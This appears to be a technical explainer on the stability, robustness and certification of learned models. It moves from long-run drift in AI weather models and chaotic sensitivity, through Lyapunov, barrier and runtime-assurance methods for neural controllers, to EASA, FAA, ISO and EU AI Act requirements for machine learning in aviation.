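If the initial error is zero, the error never exceeds 0.1 with $L=0.9$. After 50 steps, it can reach 0.5 with $L=1$, and the bound is about 11.6 with $L=1.1$. A one-step test would give all three simulators the same score. It also uses true states as inputs, while in a long run the simulator receives its own predictions. These may differ from its training data, so the error added at each step may also exceed the 0.01 limit.

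A constant above 1 permits divergence but doesn't prove it. Suppose each step multiplies the error by

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&2\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Ten steps with this matrix shrink every error to less than 4% of its original size. The bound allows growth of about 1,800 times over the same ten steps, because a single step can stretch an error by a factor of 2.1. The bound is loose because $A$ stretches errors mainly in one direction and then turns them into another, where they shrink.

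*Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability* (2026) states that a simulator is stable if the eigenvalues of its Jacobian do not exceed 1 in size. This is a good guide when the Jacobian stays the same, but in most simulators the Jacobian changes with the state. If it alternates between a matrix $A$ and its transpose, errors can grow 4.5 times every two steps, even though all the eigenvalues are 0.5. A Lipschitz constant below 1 rules out this growth. According to the paper, however, forcing the whole simulator to shrink differences between states conflicts with shocks and turbulence, so its method varies the constraint from place to place.

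### Weather models that run for years

Learned weather models typically predict the global atmosphere six hours ahead and repeat the step. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, ran eight of them for two years, or 2,920 steps. Aurora, SFNO, Pangu-Weather and DLESyM never blew up, meaning their extreme values never started to grow exponentially. GraphCast blew up after 10 to 15 months, depending on the variable, and FourCastNet after less than two weeks.

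A model that runs on its own output can produce useless results even when its values stay finite. For example, Pangu-Weather settled into an unchanging state without seasons, probably because it doesn't receive the date as an input.

The same team also found that one-step accuracy and long-run behaviour are only loosely related. They removed the skip connections, which carry information past some of the layers, from a small version of Aurora. Its one-step loss rose by only about 11%, but its surface temperatures lost their seasonal cycle after eight days. Training the small Aurora to predict the change in the weather instead of the new state made it blow up, while the same modification improved SFNO.

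The stable models are stable partly because they correct whatever input they receive. Lehmann and colleagues started Aurora from a picture of a cat, and it still went on to produce realistic weather. When they gave it January weather with a June date, it moved to June weather within days. This tendency prevents divergence, but it also means a realistic long run may have little to do with its starting conditions.

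An unstable model can sometimes be kept stable without retraining. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies FourCastNet 3, a later model than the one in the eight-model test. FourCastNet 3 predicts the temperature, humidity and thickness of each layer of air separately, although they are physically linked. A warmer layer, for example, is thicker. A program can therefore calculate each layer's thickness from its temperature and humidity and compare it with the thickness the model predicted. In 20 uncorrected runs, the mismatch crossed a fixed threshold at least 58 days before the run failed.

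The team's corrector starts only at that crossing. From then on, it moves the layers part of the way back towards balance at every step, and corrects tropical winds and surface temperatures that leave their normal range. All 40 corrected runs lasted two years, while all 40 uncorrected runs failed. The corrected runs were on average 0.14 or 0.44 degrees too cold, depending on the starting year. The method did not stabilise another model, FuXi.

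Training on longer runs can help smaller simulators stay stable. In *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026), a network trained on very short runs diverged in long ones, while one trained on longer runs stayed stable. The paper's alternative, which needs less computation, is to keep the short runs and penalise the difference between the network's Jacobian and the true system's.

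### Why averaging blurs the forecast

Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns with equal probability. A forecast that puts the whole storm in one town has a squared error of 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, so 1 on average. A forecast of half a storm in each town always has an error of 0.5. Training on squared error therefore favours the second forecast, although it describes weather that will never happen.

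Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive the general rule. If a quantity has a standard deviation of 1 and the forecast's correlation with it is $\rho$, a forecast with standard deviation $\sigma$ has an expected squared error of

$$\sigma^2+1-2\sigma\rho.$$

This is smallest at $\sigma=\rho$. If a detail can be predicted with a correlation of at most 0.6, the best forecast by this measure shows 60% of the detail's natural variation.

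Position errors affect small features most because a small displacement moves them entirely out of place. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates that the penalty for a 50 km error is 1,600 times as large for a small storm system as for a planetary wave. That figure comes from an approximation for small displacements, and the paper's exact formula gives about 1,300. By the exact formula, the penalty for leaving the small storm out is about half the penalty for misplacing it by 50 km.

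Subich and colleagues changed the loss so that it scores the strength of the features at each scale separately from their position. After retraining with this loss, GraphCast could represent details as fine as 160 km, compared with 1,250 km before, and it predicted the strength of tropical cyclones better. They also found that GraphCast's forecasts became smoother when its training covered 12 steps instead of one. Engineers who train on long runs to gain stability should therefore check that the model still produces extremes.

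### When a model is not sensitive enough

In the real atmosphere, tiny differences grow very quickly. This growth starts in storm clouds, spreads to larger scales and limits useful forecasts to about two weeks, however good the initial measurements are. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested whether Pangu-Weather reproduces the butterfly effect. They started five forecasts from states that differed by a thousandth of today's measurement uncertainty. In Pangu-Weather, the variance of the winds across the forecasts grew about threefold in three days, five orders of magnitude less than in a conventional physics model. When the initial differences were as large as today's uncertainty, Pangu-Weather was much more realistic, with about half the variance of the conventional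 model.

Pangu-Weather is not sensitive enough to small changes in its input. It would do well in a test that rewards small output changes, but someone relying on its results would wrongly conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. An engineer who uses such a simulator to estimate how far a small disturbance can spread will greatly underestimate the spread.

Later models have not clearly solved the problem. A follow-up paper, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026), tested six models, including Pangu-Weather. In some, errors grew quickly at first, but the growth came from numerical noise spread evenly over the map, not from areas of rain. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast growth disappeared when the researchers ran the models on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor.

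*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examines four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors reached larger scales in all four, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales poorly. The evidence is clearest for a version of NeuralGCM, in which the small-scale spread among forecasts started at less than a tenth of what it should have been and remained too low. The other three models started with almost the full spread at that scale, which left little room for growth.

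Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the sensitivity is missing because the training data leave out small, fast processes. They trained 12 networks of the same design on a simple chaotic system. Networks trained on all its variables at short intervals reproduced the rapid growth of errors, while those trained on only the slow variables at long intervals did not. But the networks with complete data predicted the slow variables about seven times worse.

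The official Pangu-Weather models, which use different time steps, show the same trade-off. The 24-hour version makes useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead and lacks the rapid growth. The one-hour version shows something like it, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. Low sensitivity seems to be one reason these models forecast so well. It suits an engineer who wants the most likely weather next week, but it makes the models a poor choice for estimating how wrong that forecast could be.

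### Three ways to show that a loop stays safe

A controller can cancel errors as well as amplify them, so engineers analyse it together with the machine it controls.

The small-gain condition treats the loop as two amplifiers. Suppose an aircraft's largest sideways offset $y$ is at most $g_1$ times the largest steering command plus the effect $d$ of the wind, and the largest command is at most $g_2$ times the largest offset. Then $y\le g_1g_2\,y+d$, so if $g_1g_2<1$,

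$$y\le\frac{d}{1-g_1g_2}.$$

With $g_1=2$, $g_2=0.4$ and $d=0.3$ m, the offset never exceeds 1.5 m. If the controller is a network that gives no command at zero offset, its Lipschitz constant can serve as $g_2$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it ignores the direction of the steering. It does not apply to a machine that is unstable on its own, because such a machine has no finite $g_1$.

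A Lyapunov function can handle such machines. It assigns each state a number $V(x)$, similar to an energy, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If every step from $x$ to the next state $g(x)$ lowers it,

$$V(g(x))<V(x)\quad\text{for all }x\ne0,$$

the system settles at the target. Take a machine that moves from $x$ to $1.2x+0.5x^3+u$, where $u$ is the command. Without a command, any error grows. With $u=-0.7x$, the next state is $0.5x+0.5x^3$, and $V=x^2$ falls whenever $x$ is between −1 and 1. This range is the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system returns to the target. From 1.1, the next state is 1.22, and the system runs away.

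A barrier function shows only that the system stays out of danger, not that it settles. The function $h(x)$ is positive or zero in the safe set and negative outside it, and the controller must ensure that

$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le1.$$

If $h$ starts positive, it never becomes negative. For an aircraft that must stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, $h$ could be $1.5-|x|$. With $\alpha=0.2$, each step may use up at most a fifth of the remaining margin, so from an offset of 0.5 m, the next offset can be at most 0.7 m. If a learned controller's command would move the aircraft 0.4 m outwards, a filter reduces the move to 0.2 m. The filter works only if some available command always satisfies the condition. An aircraft pointing sharply towards the edge may have no such command, so its safe set must account for heading and speed as well as offset.

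### Learned Lyapunov functions

Finding a Lyapunov function by hand is hard for complicated machines, so researchers train a network to represent it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, train the controller and the Lyapunov function together:

1. Start with a small box of states around the target. Train both networks on states inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction.
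2. Regularly simulate the system from inside that estimate, and enlarge the box to include the farthest states that it visits before settling.
3. Search for states where $V$ fails to fall, add them to the training data and continue until the search finds no more.
4. Use a verification tool to prove that $V$ falls throughout the final region, apart from a small area around the target.

Choosing the training states carefully matters because the region can be tiny. For a cart that balances a pole, the region filled less than 1% of the box, so nearly all random samples would fall outside the region. The method's regions had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. For the systems the team could verify, α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, an older solver.

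The area around the target needs special treatment because tiny errors in the network can make $V$ rise there. A later tutorial, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), gives an example in which the tool checks that $V$ at the next step is less than $0.9V+10^{-6}$. This is the same recursion as for the simulator's error, so $V$ falls to about $10^{-5}$ and may never reach zero. The proof also holds only inside the box that the tool checked, so engineers use a region $V\le c$ that lies entirely within the box. A system that starts in that region can't leave it.

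The verified systems still have few state variables. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses dReal to verify a network that holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet, a system with three state variables. The annual verification competition includes a system with six, a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Kaulen and colleagues report that a new technique in α,β-CROWN cut the time for verifying neural Lyapunov functions by more than half. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) leaves systems with many variables to future work.

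A proof also depends on the equations of motion. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's drone benchmark replaces those equations with a small network that approximates them, which makes the problem easier for the tools to solve. The proof then applies to a real drone only if it accounts for the approximation error, wind and wear.

In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes certificates and a solver or the proof checker Lean checks them. In one test problem, a published controller did not hold the system exactly at its target, so the paper added that as a requirement.

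### Jittery controllers

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in simulation, to maximise a reward. The National Academies credit it with producing highly effective controllers for complex systems, but warn that these controllers can become unstable and cause crashes. A reward that measures only how well the machine follows its path does not penalise rapid switching between extreme commands. This switching makes a real motor heat up and wear out, which the simulation may not show.

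A steep controller also turns sensor noise into motion. If a command ranges from 0 to 1 and the controller's slope is 50, noise of 0.01 in the measurement moves the command by half its range. In 2021, Siddharth Mysore and colleagues reduced this by adding two penalties to training:

$$\lambda_T\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\|+\lambda_S\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\|.$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the command in state $s$, and $\bar s_t$ is a slightly altered copy of $s_t$. The first term penalises sudden changes over time, and the second penalises different commands in similar states. On a real four-rotor drone, the smoother controllers used almost 80% less power. This is strong evidence that jitter matters on hardware, though from only one type of drone. Like other training penalties, these terms provide no guarantees away from the training data.

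Too much smoothing is dangerous for a machine that needs active control. In the Lyapunov example, the machine multiplies small errors by 1.2 at each step, so a command of $-kx$ stabilises it only if $k$ is above 0.2. If a smoothness penalty lowers $k$ to 0.1, errors grow by 10% per step. At 50 steps per second, a deviation of 1 mm grows to 12 cm in a second.

A controller that usually performs well can also be sensitive to its starting state. Rory Young and Nicolas Pugeault showed in 2024 that controllers trained by reinforcement learning can make simulated robots move chaotically, so that a tiny change in state leads to a very different path. The total reward may hardly change, for instance if a robot walks equally well along either path. But an engineer who needs to know where the robot will be can't rely on a test that started from a slightly different position.

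### Handing over to a simpler controller

Runtime assurance requires no proof about the learned controller. The learned controller may do anything while the machine stays within the set of states from which a simple, verified controller can recover. A monitor tracks the machine's state, and the simple controller takes over before the machine leaves that set. A Lyapunov function for the simple controller can define the set.

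The switch has to come early enough. Suppose a car travels at $v=10$ m/s towards an obstacle, and the backup controller can brake at $b=5$ m/s². The monitor and brakes take $\tau=0.3$ s to respond, during which the learned controller might accelerate at $a=2$ m/s². The car then needs a distance of

$$v\tau+\tfrac12a\tau^2+\frac{(v+a\tau)^2}{2b}=14.3\text{ m}.$$

The engineer needs to know the safe set, which here depends on the road's grip. The monitor needs trustworthy estimates of speed and distance, and the backup needs time to act. Stopping is also not a safe backup for some machines, such as an aircraft in flight.

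Errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee. If the speed reading is 8 m/s when the car is travelling at 10 m/s, the monitor doesn't switch until the obstacle is 9.9 m away, and the car hits it at about 6.7 m/s. If the distance estimate can be up to 5 m too long, the monitor must switch at 19.3 m instead of 14.3 m. Larger margins cause more frequent takeovers, many of them unnecessary. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues note in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) that replacing a learned system with a traditional one at safety thresholds works in many settings but limits what the learned system can do.

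No fixed margin helps if the camera fails to detect the obstacle, because the monitor then has no distance to check. The taxiing network that mistook a side stripe for the centreline would cause a similar failure. A monitor that used the same estimate would place the aircraft near the centre and leave the learned controller in charge. Even if the monitor did switch to a backup controller, a backup with the same estimate would steer towards the stripe. The monitor and the backup therefore need a position from another source, such as accurate satellite navigation.

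## How do safety rules turn these properties into requirements?

EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, set out what it expects of learned models before they enter service in a Concept Paper, whose Issue 2 appeared in March 2024. The paper lists objectives and, for most of them, the evidence that EASA expects to accept. It covers models that assist a person or share tasks with one. It isn't binding, but applicants can use it until formal rules exist.

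Regulators accept a disciplined development process for conventional flight software instead of a measured failure rate. EASA keeps this process for learned models, but if the safety assessment is quantitative, it also requires performance measurements that give a conservative estimate of how often each kind of failure will occur.

The table lists the main objectives on generalisation, stability and robustness.

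| Objective | What the applicant provides | Evidence EASA expects |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04, LM-14 | A numerical bound on the generalisation gap, and a check of that bound | Learning theory or a large separate test set |
| LM-11 | An analysis of the learning algorithm's stability | The effect of altered training data, wrong labels, random starting values and training settings |
| LM-12 | Verification that the trained model is stable throughout the operational design domain (ODD) | Test cases with expected disturbances, such as sensor noise |
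| LM-13 | Verification of robustness in adverse conditions | Test cases with snow or fog, out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial examples |
| IMP-06 to IMP-10 | Verification that the installed model keeps the trained model's properties | Analysis of conversions and hardware differences, and repeated tests |

### From a test score to a failure rate

EASA accepts that theoretical bounds for large networks are often too loose to use, so it also allows bounds calculated from a test set. The applicant adds the bound to the measured error as a margin and uses the total in the safety assessment. If the total is too high, the applicant can constrain the training to get a tighter bound, or change the system around the model.

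Suppose a landing network makes one dangerous error in 1,000 independent test approaches, a separate check catches 99% of such errors, and each flight lasts two hours. The measured rate gives $0.001\times0.01/2=5\times10^{-6}$ uncaught errors per flight hour, which is within aviation's limit of $10^{-5}$ for a major failure condition. But the 95% upper confidence bound on the network's error rate is 0.47%, which would mean $2.4\times10^{-5}$ uncaught errors per flight hour, more than twice the limit. With six errors in 6,000 approaches, the measured rate would be the same, but the upper bound would be just low enough to meet the limit.

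The 99% figure needs its own evidence, and the calculation assumes that the test approaches resemble those that airlines fly. EASA points out that these errors are averages, and says in a footnote that linking machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is challenging and a subject for further investigation. It also suggests that applicants look for parts of the ODD where errors are high and limit the model's use there or add protection. This step matters because a model that fails only in low sun on a wet runway can still have a very low average error rate.

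### Stable training and stable models

EASA uses "stability" for two properties. One applies to the learning algorithm, which is stable if changing the training data slightly produces nearly the same model. An applicant could test this for LM-11 by training ten networks with different starting values and a few altered labels. If nine have an error rate near 0.1% and one has 2%, a good test result for the current network is weak evidence about the next retrained version. Agreement among all ten would show that training is repeatable, though they could still share a dangerous failure.

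A trained model is stable, in EASA's definition, if for chosen positive numbers $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$

$$\|x'-x\|<\delta\;\Rightarrow\;\|f(x')-f(x)\|<\varepsilon.$$

A model with Lipschitz constant $L$ satisfies this definition whenever $L\delta\le\varepsilon$. The definition is weaker than a Lipschitz bound because it allows the output to jump by any amount below $\varepsilon$.

A classifier can't satisfy the definition everywhere, because its answer changes abruptly at the boundary between classes. The applicant must therefore either apply the definition to the scores that determine the answer, or state how far an input must be from the boundary for the stability requirement to apply.

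The definition covers every pair of nearby inputs, but EASA accepts a finite number of test cases for LM-12. This is reasonable for sensor noise, since random noise almost never lines up with a network's most sensitive direction. The applicant also chooses the acceptable levels, and EASA's main condition is that the disturbance should be representative of the ODD. Two companies could therefore submit the same kind of landing aid with very different values of $\varepsilon$.

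### Robustness in adverse conditions

EASA defines robustness as the ability to "maintain its level of performance under all foreseeable conditions". For a learned component, it splits this into generalisation and robustness in adverse conditions, which LM-13 covers. EASA calls formal methods promising for LM-13 but says they seem limited to local evaluations, which fits the competition results for image networks. It also suggests searching for adversarial examples and retraining on them. Changing the data or the training afterwards may invalidate the test set, in which case the applicant needs a new one.

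Passing a robustness test doesn't by itself give a failure rate. If an applicant draws 500 foggy approaches at random and the model makes no dangerous errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on its error rate in fog, with 95% confidence. If an engineer instead picks the 500 hardest foggy pictures, the test may reveal more faults but gives no such bound, because nobody knows how often pictures like those occur in service.

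EASA also wants performance tests to cover every pair of ODD parameters. Suppose an ODD has ten parameters, such as distance, bank angle and sun height, each divided into five ranges. There are 45 pairs of parameters with 25 combinations each, so the tests must cover 1,125 pairs of ranges. Covering every combination of all ten parameters would take almost ten million tests. But a model that fails only when low sun, a wet runway and fresh markings occur together could pass the pairwise tests, because no two of those conditions are enough to cause the failure.

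The list of parameters can also be incomplete. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls the ODD a key component of the developer's argument, partly because it guides the choice of data. If the developer leaves the colour of the runway markings off the list, for instance, both the training data and the coverage check may miss it. EASA calls an input a "novelty" if it fits all the listed parameters but would have fallen outside a properly described ODD.

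### The model on the aircraft

Developers usually train a network on one kind of computer and then convert it to run on another, which can change its outputs. For example, an installed distance estimator that stores its output in 8 bits over a range of 6,000 m can report distances only in steps of about 23.5 m, so rounding alone adds an error of up to 12 m.

Under EASA's objectives, a conversion that changes the model's behaviour goes back to the training stage for assessment. For other conversions, IMP-06 requires the applicant to verify that the model's properties are preserved, which EASA expects to need specific techniques such as formal methods. IMP-07 covers differences between the two computers, for example in their mathematical libraries. An applicant can skip it by verifying all the properties on the aircraft's hardware. IMP-08 to IMP-10 then require the applicant to repeat the performance,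 stability and robustness tests on the installed model. Graphics processors still need specific guidance, partly because the order and timing of their operations can vary.

The Concept Paper also sets out what an applicant must repeat after a change. An applicant who moves an approved function to another airport must repeat the work on generalisation, stability and robustness. Moving an unchanged model to new hardware requires repeating the installation tests, but the evidence from training remains valid.

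### What a function's criticality changes

Aircraft engineers give each piece of software an assurance level from A to E. The level usually depends on the severity of the failure an error could contribute to, with A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor failures. Level E is for software whose failure would not affect safety. EASA will initially reject learned components that contain anything at level A or B, because experience is limited and there is no agreed way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives. In conventional designs, redundancy can justify a lower level for each part, but EASA doesn't allow this inside a learned component.

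This limit makes direct evidence much more practical. By the rule of three, showing that a function meets the $10^{-5}$ limit for a major failure takes 300,000 hours without such a failure. A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could collect those hours in a year with the model running in the background and its answers hidden from the crew. A function with a limit of $10^{-9}$ would need 10,000 times as many hours.

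Below the limit, the assurance level still changes what an applicant must do. EASA requires an independent check for some objectives and leaves others to the applicant's discretion. It also grades systems by their authority, from Level 1A systems, which only present information, to Level 3B systems, which act without human supervision. Authority is separate from criticality, since a display that only informs a pilot can still be safety-critical.

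EASA also rules out online learning, in which a model keeps adjusting its parameters while in service. This follows from the rest of the scheme, because every test result applies to one fixed model.

EASA lets an applicant who can't fully meet the learning objectives compensate with a monitor and a conventional backup system, but these can't make up for gaps in the safety assessment. It also asks for evidence that redundant parts have uncorrelated errors, which is hard to provide for two networks trained on similar data. After approval, the operator has to record data and compare it with thresholds set in advance to detect distribution shift.

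Meeting every objective therefore doesn't guarantee a tolerable failure rate. Existing aviation rules set the failure-rate limit for the whole system, while the applicant proposes the thresholds for the model. The safety assessment has to show that meeting those thresholds keeps the system within its limit. A stability test with an arbitrary $\varepsilon$ doesn't help show this unless the applicant demonstrates that errors below $\varepsilon$ are harmless.

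### Trying out the methods

EASA commissioned a two-year project to find practical methods for the hardest objectives. The project's 2024 summary, *MLEAP* (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues), describes three test cases. The first turns air traffic controllers' speech into text. The target is to get at most 10% of words wrong despite noise and different accents. The second looks for dents and lightning damage on aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%. The third uses networks to reproduce the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones.

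Such targets are very different from a failure rate. If each word has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a ten-word instruction will contain at least one error about 65% of the time. Whether that matters depends on which words are wrong and whether a person checks them.

Belkacem and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the methods they tested could isolate any of these factors, and every method required expert analysis. The methods gave useful information about tables and images, but not about numerical representations of speech.

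They also warn that some generalisation measures based on the size of a network's weights are negatively correlated with generalisation. An applicant who chose between two networks using such a measure would tend to pick the one that generalises worse. This is a good reason to prefer bounds from a fresh test set for LM-04, even if collecting one costs more.

### The drafts of 2025 and 2026

EASA published its first formal proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The consultation lasted three months (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, 2025). EASA plans a second proposal to link the general requirements to the existing rules for each part of aviation.

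EASA's statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* show that the NPA keeps two of the Concept Paper's main restrictions. It initially limits the criticality of AI systems and bars learning during operation. Developers can still retrain a model offline and release it through a controlled change process. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. Taken literally, this position would probably exclude most large networks, however well they performed in tests.

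In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules) and advanced automation (where the responsible person may be remote or absent). Applicants should check the wording of each Issue 2 objective against this draft.

Issue 2's definition of stability is not enough for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. A controller that barely responds to its input easily passes a test of model stability, but it may be too weak to stabilize a machine that is unstable on its own. A learned controller also needs evidence that the whole feedback loop is stable, such as a Lyapunov function.

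For a conference in September 2026, EASA described assurance evidence as including robustness testing, performance monitoring and a clear link to the safety assessment. Industry is also preparing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983. In slides from August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) explained that the standard is needed because engineers can't trace the low-level design of a learned model directly to the functions it has to perform.

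### The FAA, ISO and the EU AI Act

The FAA, the US regulator, has taken a more case-by-case approach. It can set requirements for a novel design in issue papers, which apply to a particular project. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA favours starting with lower-risk uses and separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" ones, which keep changing. Project-specific requirements can fit a design closely, but they make it harder for an applicant to know in advance what evidence will be enough.

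ISO/IEC standards and EASA define "robustness" differently: the ISO/IEC definition refers to performance under any circumstances, and EASA's to performance under foreseeable conditions. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 standard on formal methods for neural networks, treats stability as one of the properties for assessing robustness, whereas EASA gives stability its own objective. EASA's use of "robustness" covers rare cases, unfamiliar inputs and attacks, and Belkacem and colleagues also note that it can differ from the use in ISO/IEC standards. A supplier might therefore correctly describe a network as robust under ISO/IEC 24029-2 because its output stays the same under small pixel changes, but an applicant who bought that network would still have to test it in snow and fog for EASA.

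ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI technology into classes by how far existing functional safety standards can cover it. The standards can't fully cover technology in the middle class, so engineers have to identify the properties they need and find other ways to achieve them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts road-vehicle safety standards to AI and includes robustness and generalisation among the properties to consider. Neither document sets a general numerical limit on a model's errors.

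Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Backup systems are one way to achieve robustness, and systems must have measures against adversarial examples and corrupted training data where appropriate. Unlike EASA, the Act allows systems to keep learning in service if the provider addresses the risk that biased outputs become future inputs.

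Article 15 of the AI Act applies to aircraft only indirectly, through aviation rules that must take the Act's requirements into account. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposes amending both the AI Act and the main aviation safety regulation to simplify how the AI rules take effect.

### Functions close to approval

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual landing, traffic detection and maintenance inspection among the uses under study. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first applications to be systems that warn pilots of a possible runway overrun, followed by traffic detection. Both alert a crew that can still act on other information, which makes it easier to keep the learned part below level B. More independent systems may take much longer. Andrew Mitchell,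 a head of pilot training quoted by Halldale, says EASA doesn't expect to approve Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, or Level 3B systems before 2050.

Driverless taxis reached the public under very different rules. US carmakers certify their own vehicles to federal safety standards, which don't set an error limit for a driving network. States can require permits, as California does, but Waymo didn't need a federal regulator to approve bounds on its networks' generalisation or stability before carrying passengers. It relied on its own safety reviews, and the large set of crash data that now supports its safety claims came from driving on public roads.
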